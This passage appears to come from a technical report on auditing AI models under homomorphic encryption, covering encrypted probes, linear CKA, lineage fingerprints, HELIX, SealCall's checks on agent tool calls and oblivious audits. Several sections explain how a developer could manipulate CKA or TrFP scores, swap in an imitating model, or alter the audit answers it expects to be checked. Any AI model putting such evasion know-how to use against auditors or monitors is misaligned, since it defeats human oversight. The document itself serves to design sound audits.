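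If every substitution adds the same amount to the distance, the protocol only has to check whether two tokens match. The parties can use a public rule to sort the vocabulary at random into 64 groups and then compare groups instead of tokens. This takes 6,400 ciphertexts, not many more than the 5,200 for a scanpath of the same length. Two different tokens fall into the same group one time in 64, so the computed distance is slightly too low.

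The parties could also give substitutions between related words a lower penalty. They would need a public table that gives every token a vector of, say, 64 numbers, with similar vectors for related words. Alice encrypts the vectors for her 100 tokens, which again takes 6,400 ciphertexts, and Bob computes each substitution penalty from an inner product. This adds about 0.2 seconds per cell. The penalties also take many different values, so the masked values may reveal more to Alice.

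Both repairs still require computing a minimum for every cell. The parties can avoid these minimums by using a public embedding model to turn each whole answer into one vector. *Batched Paillier-Based Hamming-Distance Computation over Binary Embeddings* (2026) compares vectors of zeros and ones by counting the positions where they differ. Its software packs many bits into one plaintext, so one addition can compare many positions.

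In that system, the client encrypts the data and also decodes the results. Packing in this way would be unsafe between a developer and an auditor, because the key holder would see the sum at every position and could subtract its own bit to read the other party's. Without packing, the other party can add up the differences before returning anything. Where its own bit is 0, it adds the encrypted bit x, and where its own bit is 1, it adds 1 − x. The key holder then sees only the total number of differing bits. For 512 bits, this takes 512 encryptions, or less than three minutes.

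Generated text is a poor basis for comparison because a model that picks its tokens at random can answer the same prompt differently each time. It is better to feed an agreed text into both parties' models and compare the next-token probabilities at chosen positions. The positions then line up automatically, and the comparison is again a sum of products.

### Private probes

In task C, the auditor has a secret linear probe with weights w_i and wants the probe's reading, Σw_i a_i, for the developer's activations a_i. Either party could encrypt its values, but the auditor should be the one to do it. If the developer encrypted its activations and decrypted the readings, it would know both for every prompt. Each prompt would then give it one linear equation in the secret weights, and 4,096 equations are usually enough to solve for 4,096 weights.

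The auditor therefore encrypts the weights under its own key, which takes 22 minutes for 4,096 weights. It can reuse the ciphertexts for every prompt. For each reply, the developer computes the encrypted reading, blinds it and returns it. This takes about 14 seconds, so 1,000 replies take about four hours. If the auditor wants the average reading over all tokens in a reply, the developer can average the activations first, because the probe is linear.

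A probe that is a small neural network, like those of Goyal and colleagues, cannot be computed with addition alone. If its first layer has 64 units, the developer could compute the 64 weighted sums under encryption, and the auditor could decrypt them and compute the rest of the probe. But the auditor would learn 64 numbers about each reply instead of one, and the developer's part would take 64 times as long.

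The auditor also needs to know whether a probe made for one version of a model still works on the next. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. The probe was right about 80% of the time on fine-tuned versions of that model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on unrelated models. A probe may therefore still work after some further training, but its readings mean little if the developer has switched to an unrelated model.

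A developer can also break a probe by reordering the model's neurons and adjusting the model's weights to match. The model's answers stay the same, but the probe's weights now multiply the wrong activations. Linear CKA avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

### How linear CKA works

The tenth neuron in one model usually doesn't correspond to the tenth neuron in another, and the two layers may not even have the same width. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares prompts within each model first. Linear CKA gives two models a high score if the same pairs of prompts have similar activations in both.

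Suppose both models run the same m prompts. Each party puts its activations in a table with one row per prompt and one column per neuron, and subtracts each column's average from that column. This is called centring. The party then computes the inner product of every pair of rows. The results form its Gram matrix, which has m rows and m columns whatever the width of the layer. With K for one party's Gram matrix and L for the other's,

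CKA = ΣK_ij L_ij / (√ΣK_ij^2 × √ΣL_ij^2).

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, with each matrix read as a long vector. Each party can divide its vector by the vector's length beforehand, and CKA is then the sum of the products of matching entries.

For example, suppose one model has two neurons, another has one, and both process three prompts. After centring, the first model's activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second model's are 1, 0 and −1.

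| Pair of prompts | First model's inner product | Second model's inner product | Times the pair occurs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5. The Gram matrices have lengths √10 and 2, so the score is 5 / (2√10), or 0.79.

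Reordering the neurons or rotating the activations leaves the inner products unchanged, and multiplying all activations by the same number makes no difference after scaling. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately did not make their measure ignore every invertible linear transformation. They proved that a measure that does so can't tell models apart when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are prompts (for example, 4,096 neurons and 500 prompts) and each model's activations for the different prompts are linearly independent.

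### Computing CKA under encryption

The two parties can compute linear CKA as follows.

1. Each party runs the shared prompts through its own model, leaves out the outlier coordinates and computes its centred Gram matrix.
2. Each party scales its matrix to length 1 and encodes the entries as 16-bit integers.
3. The auditor encrypts its entries under its own key and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer raises each ciphertext to its own matching entry, multiplies all the results, blinds the product and returns one ciphertext.
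5. The auditor decrypts it and divides by the scale to get the score.

For 500 prompts, the Gram matrix has 250,000 entries. It is symmetric, so the auditor needs to encrypt only the diagonal and the entries on one side of it, 500 × 501 / 2 = 125,250 in all. The developer doubles its own off-diagonal entries to make up for the missing half. It handles its negative entries separately and inverts their product once, because encoding each as a number just below n would make the exponents very long.

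The encryptions take about 11 hours, or about two hours at the speed of Ozdel and colleagues' program, and the auditor can spread them over many cores. The ciphertexts take up 96 MB. The developer's part takes about seven minutes, and the auditor can decrypt the result in less than a second. Rounding to 16 bits changes the score only in about the fifth decimal place.

The developer could also compute the same sum directly from the activations. Kornblith and colleagues show that, for centred activations, ΣK_ij L_ij equals the sum of the squared inner products between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. Verma derives this step by step in *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail*. For two layers of width 4,096 and 500 prompts, this takes 4,096 × 4,096 × 500, or about 8.4 × 10^9, scalar multiplications, which would take one core more than ten months. The developer would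 then have to square about 17 million encrypted numbers, which Paillier doesn't allow without the key holder's help. Computing the Gram matrices first avoids both problems, because each party does its own squaring before encryption.

*A Study of Secure Algorithms for Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) divides the work similarly between two organisations that hold different facts about the same people. Each organisation computes its own inner products unencrypted, and the protocol combines them with a single encrypted addition.

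The number of encryptions grows with the square of the number of prompts:

| Prompts | Encryptions | Time on one core | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20,100 | 1.8 hours | 15 MB |
| 500 | 125,250 | 11 hours | 96 MB |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 44 hours | 384 MB |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 185 days | 38 GB |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that scores for most language models stabilized after 200 to 300 prompts. Image models may need many more inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA stabilized only with about 10,000 images.

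If the parties need that many inputs, they can work in batches. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a version of CKA that adds up results from small batches, because it is difficult to keep all the activations in memory at once. This version also suits encryption because each party can still do its own scaling. Twenty batches of 500 would take about nine days of computation instead of 185.

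### Correcting the score for too few prompts

Ordinary linear CKA gives misleadingly high scores when a layer has many more neurons than there are prompts. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples and a width of 8,192. For unrelated random numbers, the score is roughly d / (d + m), where d is the width and m is the number of samples. With 500 prompts and a width of 4,096, they would score about 0.89.

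This happens because random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular, so their inner products with one another are small compared with their inner products with themselves, which lie on the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Both Gram matrices therefore look alike, with diagonal entries much larger than the rest.

A corrected version, debiased CKA, ignores the diagonal and lowered the score in Tang and colleagues' test to 0.001. Their formula contains three separate sums, but the parties can rearrange it so that each corrects its own matrix. A party starts with the uncentred Gram matrix and sets the diagonal to zero. If R_i is then the total of row i and T the total of the whole matrix, it replaces every entry off the diagonal with

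K_ij − (R_i + R_j) / (m − 2) + T / ((m − 1)(m − 2)).

After that, the parties scale their matrices and follow the same protocol. They need slightly fewer encryptions (124,750 for 500 prompts) because the diagonal is zero. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that corrected scores range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

Some uncertainty remains even after the correction. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that CKA has no unbiased estimator, and found that its variance depended on the number of samples very differently across experiments. The parties should therefore not rely on a general formula for the margin of error. Instead, each can split the prompts into several sets and measure, without encryption, how much the score between two of its own models varies from set to set.

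### What a high score tells an auditor

In practice, CKA is mainly used to compare whole models to find out whether one was made from another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues proposed REEF, which uses CKA this way, for developers who suspect that someone has fine-tuned their open model and presented it as new. They ran 200 questions through Llama-2-7b and other models, and compared the activations for the last token. Models derived from Llama-2-7b scored 0.96 on average and unrelated ones 0.24. Removing up to 90% of a model's parameters did not hide its origin. *FNF* (2026) called REEF the best-performing method based on internal activations.

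Later tests of REEF have been less favourable. Tang and colleagues applied it to 56 models from seven families, treating pairs that scored above 0.5 as related. It correctly classified every related pair, but it also classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related, with an average score of 0.73. In a smaller set of 14 models, correcting for the number of prompts lowered the average for unrelated pairs only from 0.72 to 0.65. The corrected method still rated one small Qwen model as more similar to a separately trained Qwen model (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674).

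Training itself seems to make models more similar. When Tang and colleagues replaced the weights of seven unrelated models with random ones, the average corrected score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. They suggest that models trained on similar data for similar tasks develop similar activations.

The results also depend on details of the test. *SELF* (2025) found that scores between Llama-2-7b and unrelated models changed drastically with the choice of prompts, reaching 0.678 on one dataset. For one pruned descendant of Llama-2-7b, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported a score of 0.97, while Tang and colleagues got 0.42 with the same method. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before computing CKA, which the standard formula does not do. This reduces the influence of neurons with large activations, so differences in how the activations were prepared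 may explain part of the disagreement.

Relative scores are more reliable than a fixed threshold. In *Beyond QA Matching*, REEF ranked the true source of a model first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. An auditor should therefore compare the score with those of known related and unrelated models on the same prompts. The auditor can do this without encryption if it uses open models.

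CKA is too insensitive to reliably show an auditor whether a developer has changed a model since it was tested, because the developer could make large changes to the model's behaviour and keep a score close to 1. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' test, Code Llama scored 0.995 against Llama 2, even though it is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of computer code.

A direct comparison of activations is much stricter. If the weights are the same, the neurons are in the same order, so the auditor can compute the squared distance between its own activations and the developer's. If both parties first use the same random matrix to shorten their vectors to 256 entries, encrypting the vectors for 100 prompts takes a little over two hours. The auditor still has to allow for small differences in activations between machines.

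A high score does not show that two layers do the same thing, either. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) treats it only as evidence that the layers arrange their inputs similarly. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt) points out that CKA and other common measures often disagree on basic questions, such as whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

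### Changing the score without changing the model's behaviour

A developer can also manipulate CKA. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that moving some of the activations far enough in one direction can make the score between the original and altered activations very low. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the shift need not change the model's output.

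Even a single prompt can be enough. If the activations for one of m prompts move very far away and the rest stay where they are, the score approaches

(1 / (m − 1)) × (s / S) × √D,

where s is the squared length of that prompt's original centred activation vector, S is the average squared length over all prompts, and D is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. With 500 prompts, s equal to S and D equal to 25, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.01. This outlier is a whole prompt, so leaving out a few neurons with large activations does not necessarily remove it.

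Davari and colleagues then trained a small image classifier to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after training to make all the layers look similar, and 85.4% after training to make them look different. The researchers also made the chart of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. These experiments compared layers within one small network, so they do not show how easily a developer could do the same with the scores between two large language models.

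The evidence for language models is mixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to hide a model's origin by fine-tuning it to lower its CKA score, and found that this made the model unusable. Their test covers a developer that wants a low score. A developer that has secretly replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one wants a high score, and could train the cheaper model to imitate the advertised model's activations.

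Tang and colleagues propose another fingerprint, TrFP, that also needs only addition. For each prompt and layer, it records three numbers: how much the layer changes the activations relative to their size, how this change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the activations have moved since the start. After standardising these numbers, it averages the cosine similarities between the two models' triples. Each party can scale its own triples to length 1, so the score is a single inner product. For a model with 32 layers and 200 prompts, the auditor would need about 1.7 hours to encrypt 19,200 numbers. In their tests on the 56 models, TrFP classified every pair correctly at a threshold of 0.5. But as with CKA, fine-tuning hardly changes the score, so TrFP can't show whether two versions are identical.

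A developer who knows the prompts can also manipulate TrFP. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to lower their similarity to the originals on 200 known prompts. The score on those prompts fell quickly towards −1, but it stayed above 0.5 on a separate set not used in the training. In task A, both parties have to know the prompts, but the auditor can keep them secret until the comparison begins, so the developer has little time to train against them.

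## Systems that already compare representations under encryption

In 2026, researchers built several systems that compute inner products on encrypted representations. Distances, probes and linear CKA all use inner products. The systems described here all use lattice-based schemes instead of Paillier. Most protect a customer's data from a service provider, but one lets an auditor question a provider it does not trust.

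### Fitting a map between two private models

*Secure Linear Alignment of Large Language Models* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes HELIX, which lets a client use a provider's text classifier without either side handing over its model. Each side turns texts into vectors with its own embedding model. The provider's linear classifier was trained on the provider's vectors and can't use the client's directly, because they have different coordinates. The two parties first fit a linear map from the client's vectors to the provider's.

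1. Both run the same public texts through their own models, without encryption. The client's vectors form a table Z_B and the provider's a table Z_A, with one row per text.
2. The client encrypts Z_B under its own key with CKKS, a lattice-based scheme for approximate arithmetic on lists of real numbers, and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider multiplies the encrypted table by its own unencrypted one and returns the encrypted cross-covariance, Z_B^T Z_A. For every pair of coordinates, one from each model, this contains the sum of their products over all the texts.
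4. The client decrypts the cross-covariance and computes the map W = (Z_B^T Z_B + λI)^(−1) Z_B^T Z_A. This is ordinary least squares with a small penalty, λ, on large weights.

To classify a private text, the client computes its vector, applies W and encrypts the result. The provider applies its classifier to the encrypted vector and returns an encrypted score for each class, which only the client can decrypt. (One algorithm in the paper's appendix has the provider apply W under encryption instead, but the main text and the reported settings fit the version described here.)

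A developer and an auditor could use the first half of this protocol for task A. If both centre their vectors first, the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance is the numerator of linear CKA. The client can compute its own part of the denominator and needs only one number from the provider for the rest. But the client receives the whole cross-covariance, which can have millions of entries, while the protocol based on Gram matrices reveals only the score.

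Gorbett and Jana calculated linear CKA without encryption to check whether independently trained models are similar enough for a linear map between them. Scores between commercial and open embedding models ranged from 0.595 to 0.881. The formula they used was not corrected for bias, and with 2,000 texts it gives unrelated random vectors with 1,536 entries a score of about 0.43. Real embeddings vary in fewer directions, so the upward bias is probably smaller, but the scores may still overstate the similarity.

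### How much accuracy the map preserves

In the table, the provider uses Google's embedding model and the client uses OpenAI's. The public texts came from Wikipedia and IMDB film reviews. For the fourth column, the provider also revealed 128 texts from the task to improve the map. The last column shows the client's results when it trained its own classifier on those 128 texts instead of using the provider's.

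| Task (accuracy from guessing) | Provider's own vectors | Mapped, public texts only | Mapped, with 128 task texts | Client's own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment (50%) | 94.4% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| IMDB, sentiment (50%) | 96.4% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| AG News, news topics (25%) | 92.1% | 85.9% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Yahoo, question topics (10%) | 75.6% | 56.8% | 68.9% | 55.8% |
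| TREC, question types (17%) | 95.4% | 57.6% | 81.0% | 77.6% |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia categories (7%) | 99.1% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 77.8% |
| MNLI, relation between two sentences (33%) | 65.0% | 44.5% | 48.9% | 35.1% |

With public texts alone, the map works well for sentiment but loses more than a third of the accuracy on TREC and almost half on DBpedia. The extra 128 texts help a lot on DBpedia, but on SST-2 and AG News the client would do nearly as well by training its own classifier on them.

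The choice of texts seems to matter more than the restriction to a linear map. When Gorbett and Jana fitted the map on each task's full training set, the same pair of models lost only 1.4 percentage points on TREC and 0.3 on DBpedia. An auditor using such a map should therefore fit it on texts that resemble the test texts.

HELIX also did poorly on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy averaged 59.6% with the commercial embedding models and 55.6% with a fine-tuned Llama model, while guessing gives about 50%. The classifier's confidence was also less informative with mapped vectors. On DBpedia, the AUROC for recognising texts from a different dataset fell from 0.955–0.980 with the provider's own vectors to 0.538–0.715 with mapped ones.

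A map that preserves accuracy is not evidence that two models share an origin. In an unencrypted test, Gorbett and Jana mapped the last-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B into Llama-3-8B and used Llama's output layer to choose the answers. Different companies trained the two models, yet the combination got 68 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, compared with 58 for Llama alone and 70 for Qwen alone. Combinations did worse at writing longer text, where the best pairs scored 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10 with AI judges, while most of the larger models scored between 6.5 and 7.1 on their own. Success depended strongly on whether the two models split text into the same tokens.

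### Why HELIX is fast, and what Paillier would cost

HELIX is fast because each party runs its own network unencrypted and only one linear step uses encryption. With 1,536-entry vectors and two classes, that step takes about 3,000 multiplications, while running a language model takes billions. A query took less than a second on an ordinary processor, including the embedding, and used less than 1 MB of traffic.

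Gorbett and Jana used CKKS with a polynomial degree of 8,192, a 200-bit coefficient modulus and a scale of 2^40, which gives 128-bit security. Each ciphertext holds up to 4,096 numbers, so a whole embedding fits into one. They don't report how long it takes to fit the map under encryption, though fitting the map requires far more multiplications than a query.

Paillier could replace CKKS in both steps, because one factor in every multiplication is unencrypted. The following estimates again assume a 3072-bit key, one processor core and Serengil and Ozpinar's timings.

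Fitting a map between two sets of 1,536-entry vectors for 4,000 texts takes the provider 9.4 billion scalar multiplications, or almost a year. Each of the provider's numbers multiplies every entry of the client's vector for the same text, so the client can pack 69 entries into each plaintext. This reduces the provider's work to about five and a half days. The client's encryptions take about eight hours. With 100,000 texts, the number Gorbett and Jana used in one test, both would take more than 25 times as long.

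For a query, the client would need about eight minutes to encrypt 1,536 numbers. It is better to reverse the roles and let the provider encrypt its classifier under its own key. The provider packs the weights of all classes for one coordinate into one plaintext and sends the client 1,536 ciphertexts, which it has to do only once. For each text, the client then:

- multiplies each ciphertext by the matching entry of its own vector and adds up the results
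- adds an encrypted random number, which hides the scores and also blinds the ciphertext
- sends the sum to the provider, which decrypts it and returns the masked result
- subtracts the random number to get the scores.

This takes about six seconds per text for up to 69 classes and uses about 1 kilobyte of traffic. However, the client would hold an encrypted copy of the classifier, so the provider would have to rely on the key staying secure for as long as the classifier is valuable.

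HELIX protects the client's texts and model from the provider, but its security analysis leaves out a client that tries to reconstruct the classifier by choosing its queries. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) shows how easy this can be by using five encrypted queries to recover all the weights of a linear model with four inputs.

### Checking an AI agent's actions without reading them

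An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as those that send an email or change a file. An outside auditor could check each call before it runs, but would need the user's instructions and much of what the agent had read to judge it. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, give the example of an office agent that may read internal prices but must send a customer only the public version of a quotation. An auditor that checks the email unencrypted sees the internal prices even if it blocks the email.

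In SealCall, a controller on the user's side holds the secret key. The auditor's server has only the public key and evaluation keys, which let it compute on ciphertexts but not decrypt them. The controller turns the user's task, the proposed call and the relevant history into a unit vector, encrypts it with CKKS and sends it to the server. The server also holds reference vectors made from known unsafe calls and encrypted under the controller's key.

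The server computes the cosine similarity between the new vector and each reference. The controller decrypts these scores and blocks the call if the highest reaches a threshold. Because these comparisons happen after decryption, the server doesn't need to compare encrypted scores.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 calls, 535 of them unsafe, from two public collections of agent behaviour. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of unsafe calls caught with the share of alarms that were correct and has a maximum of 1. They also tried two other ways of scoring the same information. The times come from one representative model of each kind.

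| Method | F1 | Safe calls blocked | Encrypted scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall, with reference vectors | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 s |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 s |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.3 s |

Building the vector takes another half second, and none of the times include network delay. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a method reached the same decision in all 760 comparisons, so the encryption itself caused no errors.

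The reference vectors are harder to justify because logistic regression was more accurate and faster, although they do let the controller see which known unsafe call a new one resembles. At a stricter threshold, even a classifier based on the tool's name had a higher F1 than SealCall (0.846 against 0.812). This suggests that much of the benchmark can be solved without using information about what the user had authorised.

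A further test supports this. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 pairs of cases, with two wordings of each case. In each pair, the same call was safe in one case and unsafe in the other, depending on what the user's task allowed. SealCall did not get all four versions right for any pair. The other methods they tried failed in the same way, so the problem lies mainly in the information the vectors retain. SealCall could not yet reliably catch the agent in the quotation example.

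SealCall also assumes the server is semi-honest. A dishonest server could return a valid ciphertext with a false score, and the controller would not notice.

Paillier can't run SealCall as Luo and colleagues built it, because its server multiplies two encrypted vectors. But an audit firm that supplies its own references already knows them, so one side of each multiplication can be unencrypted. The firm could encrypt its references under its own key and give them to the controller, as in the reversed version of HELIX. In the tested configuration of 16 references with 256 entries each, all the references for one coordinate fit into one plaintext. Each check would then take about 1.5 seconds, roughly eight times as long as with CKKS, but would need about 1 KB of traffic, compared with 0.46 MB for SealCall's encrypted query and reply. Logistic regression, with its 1,150 inputs, would take a little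 over four seconds.

SealCall's auditor works for the agent's user and never sees the scores or the verdict. But an auditor checking a developer in task C needs to receive the result.

### Searches across organisations and encrypted activations

Narasimhan's software for the statistical language R includes a search across several organisations, each with a private embedding model and database. As in HELIX, each organisation fits a map using public examples, but it keeps the map private. The searcher encrypts a query vector, and every organisation scores the entries in its own database by computing their inner products with the encrypted query. Each organisation holds only a share of the secret key, so none can decrypt anything alone. After they all help decrypt the scores, however, the party combining the results sees the score of every entry, not just the best matches.

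This design would be useful if several auditors wanted to compare a model with their private references but did not trust any single auditor with the key. Paillier could do the same calculation, since each organisation knows its own entries, and Damgård and Jurik described a version with a shared key in 2001. Paillier would take about five seconds per database entry for vectors with 1,536 entries. Earlier versions of Narasimhan's own software supported only additively homomorphic encryption, but the new release keeps the Paillier code only for existing users.

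All of these systems use vectors computed without encryption. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with a service where this is impossible. The customer encrypts its prompt, and the provider runs Llama-3-8B on the encrypted prompt without being able to read it, so the provider can't see whether the customer is trying to get around the model's safety rules.

One of their solutions compares the model's encrypted activations with two stored directions, one associated with harmful content and one with attempts to bypass the rules. If both cosine similarities exceed their thresholds, the customer should get a refusal. The provider can't see the verdict either, so it has to calculate the reply as

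gY + (1 − g)R,

where Y is the model's answer, R is the refusal, and g is an encrypted number close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one. Since g is never exactly 0, a trace of the blocked answer would remain in the reply, and the provider adds random noise to hide it.

Paillier can't replace CKKS here because it can't multiply two encrypted values. The reply requires multiplying g by Y, both of which are encrypted, and the threshold test and most of the network also require multiplying encrypted values. HE-Guardrail protects the customer's prompts and lets the provider enforce its rules, but an outside auditor can't use it to check either party.

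### Hiding which answers an auditor will check

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a provider can manipulate an audit of its model. Suppose an auditor tests whether a model approves two groups of people at similar rates, using 200 people from each group. A provider that knows which 400 answers the auditor will use can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two of them.

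In the R²esPIR protocol, the provider answers a larger set of questions in advance and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest. The auditor then fetches the answers it wants by private information retrieval, so the provider does not learn which ones it reads. For each retrieval, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position it wants and 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies this list by its table of answers and returns the result. The digest lets the auditor check that the provider has not changed the table since committing to it.

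Retrieval took about a millisecond from a table of 128 kilobytes and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gigabytes. The provider runs its model normally, so the method also works for large networks. It only partly solves task B, in which the auditor's prompts are secret, because the provider sees all the candidate questions, although it doesn't know which ones the auditor will use.

Godinot and colleagues calculate that hiding the answers often roughly doubles the chance of catching a cheating provider. The auditor checks for cheating by including some questions whose true answers it already knows. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because the provider may be able to pass with fewer false answers than their formula gives. With 2,000 candidates, the formula gives about 220 false answers for a 95% chance of hiding the one-point difference, while a standard statistical approximation gives about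 85. That is still over 4% of all the answers, compared with 0.5% when the provider knows the questions.

Paillier could handle the encrypted part, since the provider's answers are unencrypted on its own side. The auditor wouldn't need to retrieve individual answers. It could encrypt a 1 for each person in its sample and a 0 for everyone else, with a separate slot for each group, and the provider would add up the ciphertexts of the people its model approves. For 2,000 candidates, this takes about 11 minutes and gives the auditor only the two totals. But Paillier has no equivalent of the digest, and R²esPIR assumes a dishonest provider, so the auditor would need a separate proof that the provider had added up the answers it committed to.

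### Lineage checks still use other methods

Recent methods for checking whether one model descends from another do not use homomorphic encryption, although some would suit it. Tang and colleagues, for example, compare their TrFP fingerprints unencrypted. Each fingerprint is under 0.3 MB.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a refusal vector, a direction in a model's activations associated with refusing requests. The model's owner draws random planes through the origin and records a 0 or a 1 for each plane, depending on which side the vector lies. Similar vectors give similar bit strings, so anyone can compare two models by counting the bits that differ. The owner publishes the string with a zero-knowledge proof that the string comes from the model's weights, which stay secret.

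This mainly serves a developer that wants to prove ownership of a model. An auditor could use the same strings to check a model's origin. If either side wanted to keep its string secret, they could count the differing bits under Paillier encryption. The auditor would still need the proof to know that the developer's string came from the right model.

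## Where running a whole network under encryption becomes hard

In task B, the auditor encrypts its secret prompts under its own key, and the developer has to run its whole network on numbers it can't read. HELIX avoids this by encrypting only one linear step. Gorbett and Jana note that earlier systems instead ran the entire model under encryption.

### The steps in a transformer layer

Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block.

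An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. The layer uses these shares to compute a weighted average of the values, then multiplies that average by another weight matrix.

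The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by two matrices to get two lists of 14,336 numbers each. It applies the SiLU activation function to one list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to return to 4,096 numbers. Before each part, the layer normalises the vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries.

In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues timed these steps for one layer and 128 encrypted tokens. They used the lattice-based scheme CKKS and THOR, a method other researchers had designed for a smaller model. The third column shows whether Paillier could do each step without help from the key holder.

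| Step | Operation under encryption | Paillier alone? | Time with CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two normalisations | Squares and an inverse square root | No | 0.10 s |
| Queries, keys and values | Known weights times encrypted numbers | Yes | 5.44 s |
| Attention scores | Encrypted queries times encrypted keys | No | 4.83 s |
| Softmax | Exponentials and division | No | 4.82 s |
| Average of the values | Encrypted shares times encrypted values | No | 1.95 s |
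| Attention output | Known weights times encrypted numbers | Yes | 5.39 s |
| First two feed-forward matrices | Known weights times encrypted numbers | Yes | 19.69 s |
| SiLU | Non-linear function | No | 0.40 s |
| Last feed-forward matrix | Known weights times encrypted numbers | Yes | 7.50 s |
| Other work, including refreshing ciphertexts | | | 9.12 s |

The developer knows its own weights, so multiplying by a weight matrix requires only scalar multiplication and addition. Paillier can do both, but very slowly. The layers of Llama-3-8B contain about 7 billion weights. At Serengil and Ozpinar's speed of 3.3 milliseconds per scalar multiplication, one processor core would need almost nine months to process a single token. Every token uses the same weights, so the auditor could pack nearly 70 tokens into each plaintext, which would reduce the time to about four days per token.

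Attention creates a different problem for Paillier. The queries, keys and values all depend on the secret prompt, so the developer has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other. The feed-forward block requires the same when it multiplies its two lists. After the last layer, the model also has to choose the next token. This is often the one with the largest logit, and finding it requires comparing encrypted numbers.

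### Going back to the key holder

In the edit-distance protocol, Bob had to return to Alice for every minimum because Paillier can't compare encrypted numbers. A network has the same problem whenever it applies an activation function. The simplest common one takes the larger of x and 0, which is a minimum with the signs reversed.

The first protocols for neural networks on encrypted data used the same solution. In 2006, Mauro Barni and colleagues proposed a protocol in which the model owner computes weighted sums under additively homomorphic encryption and the data owner helps with the activation functions. *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) describes a version that Claudio Orlandi and colleagues published in 2007. In that version, the model owner sends the encrypted input of each activation function to the data owner, who decrypts it, applies the function, encrypts the result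 and sends it back.

A rough calculation shows how many exchanges this would take in a language model. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 11,008 activation-function values each, as Llama-2-7b does. If every value took 0.79 seconds, the time per cell in the edit-distance protocol at 128-bit security, one token would take

32 × 11,008 × 0.79 seconds = about 77 hours.

This figure is only illustrative. An activation function is a different calculation from a minimum of three masked costs, and the total leaves out attention and the weight matrices. The parties could also work faster by handling many values at once, since the 11,008 values in a layer don't depend on one another. These values could all travel in one message, and 64 cores could reduce the 77 hours to a little over one.

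These exchanges also reveal information about the model. If the auditor knows the inputs to a layer and decrypts the weighted sums, it can solve for the layer's weights after enough prompts, just as a developer could solve for a secret probe. Orlandi and colleagues processed the neurons in random order, which makes it harder to match sums from different prompts to the same neuron. Multiplying each sum by a random positive number would hide its size, but the auditor would still see whether it was positive, negative or zero.

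Newer hybrid protocols, such as BOLT and BumbleBee, avoid this leak by splitting each sum into two additive shares, as the early edit-distance protocol did with its table entries. The two parties then apply the activation function to the shares with garbled circuits or a similar method, so neither sees the sum. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that BumbleBee needs 832 seconds and 5.6 GB of traffic per token for a model with at least 7 billion weights.

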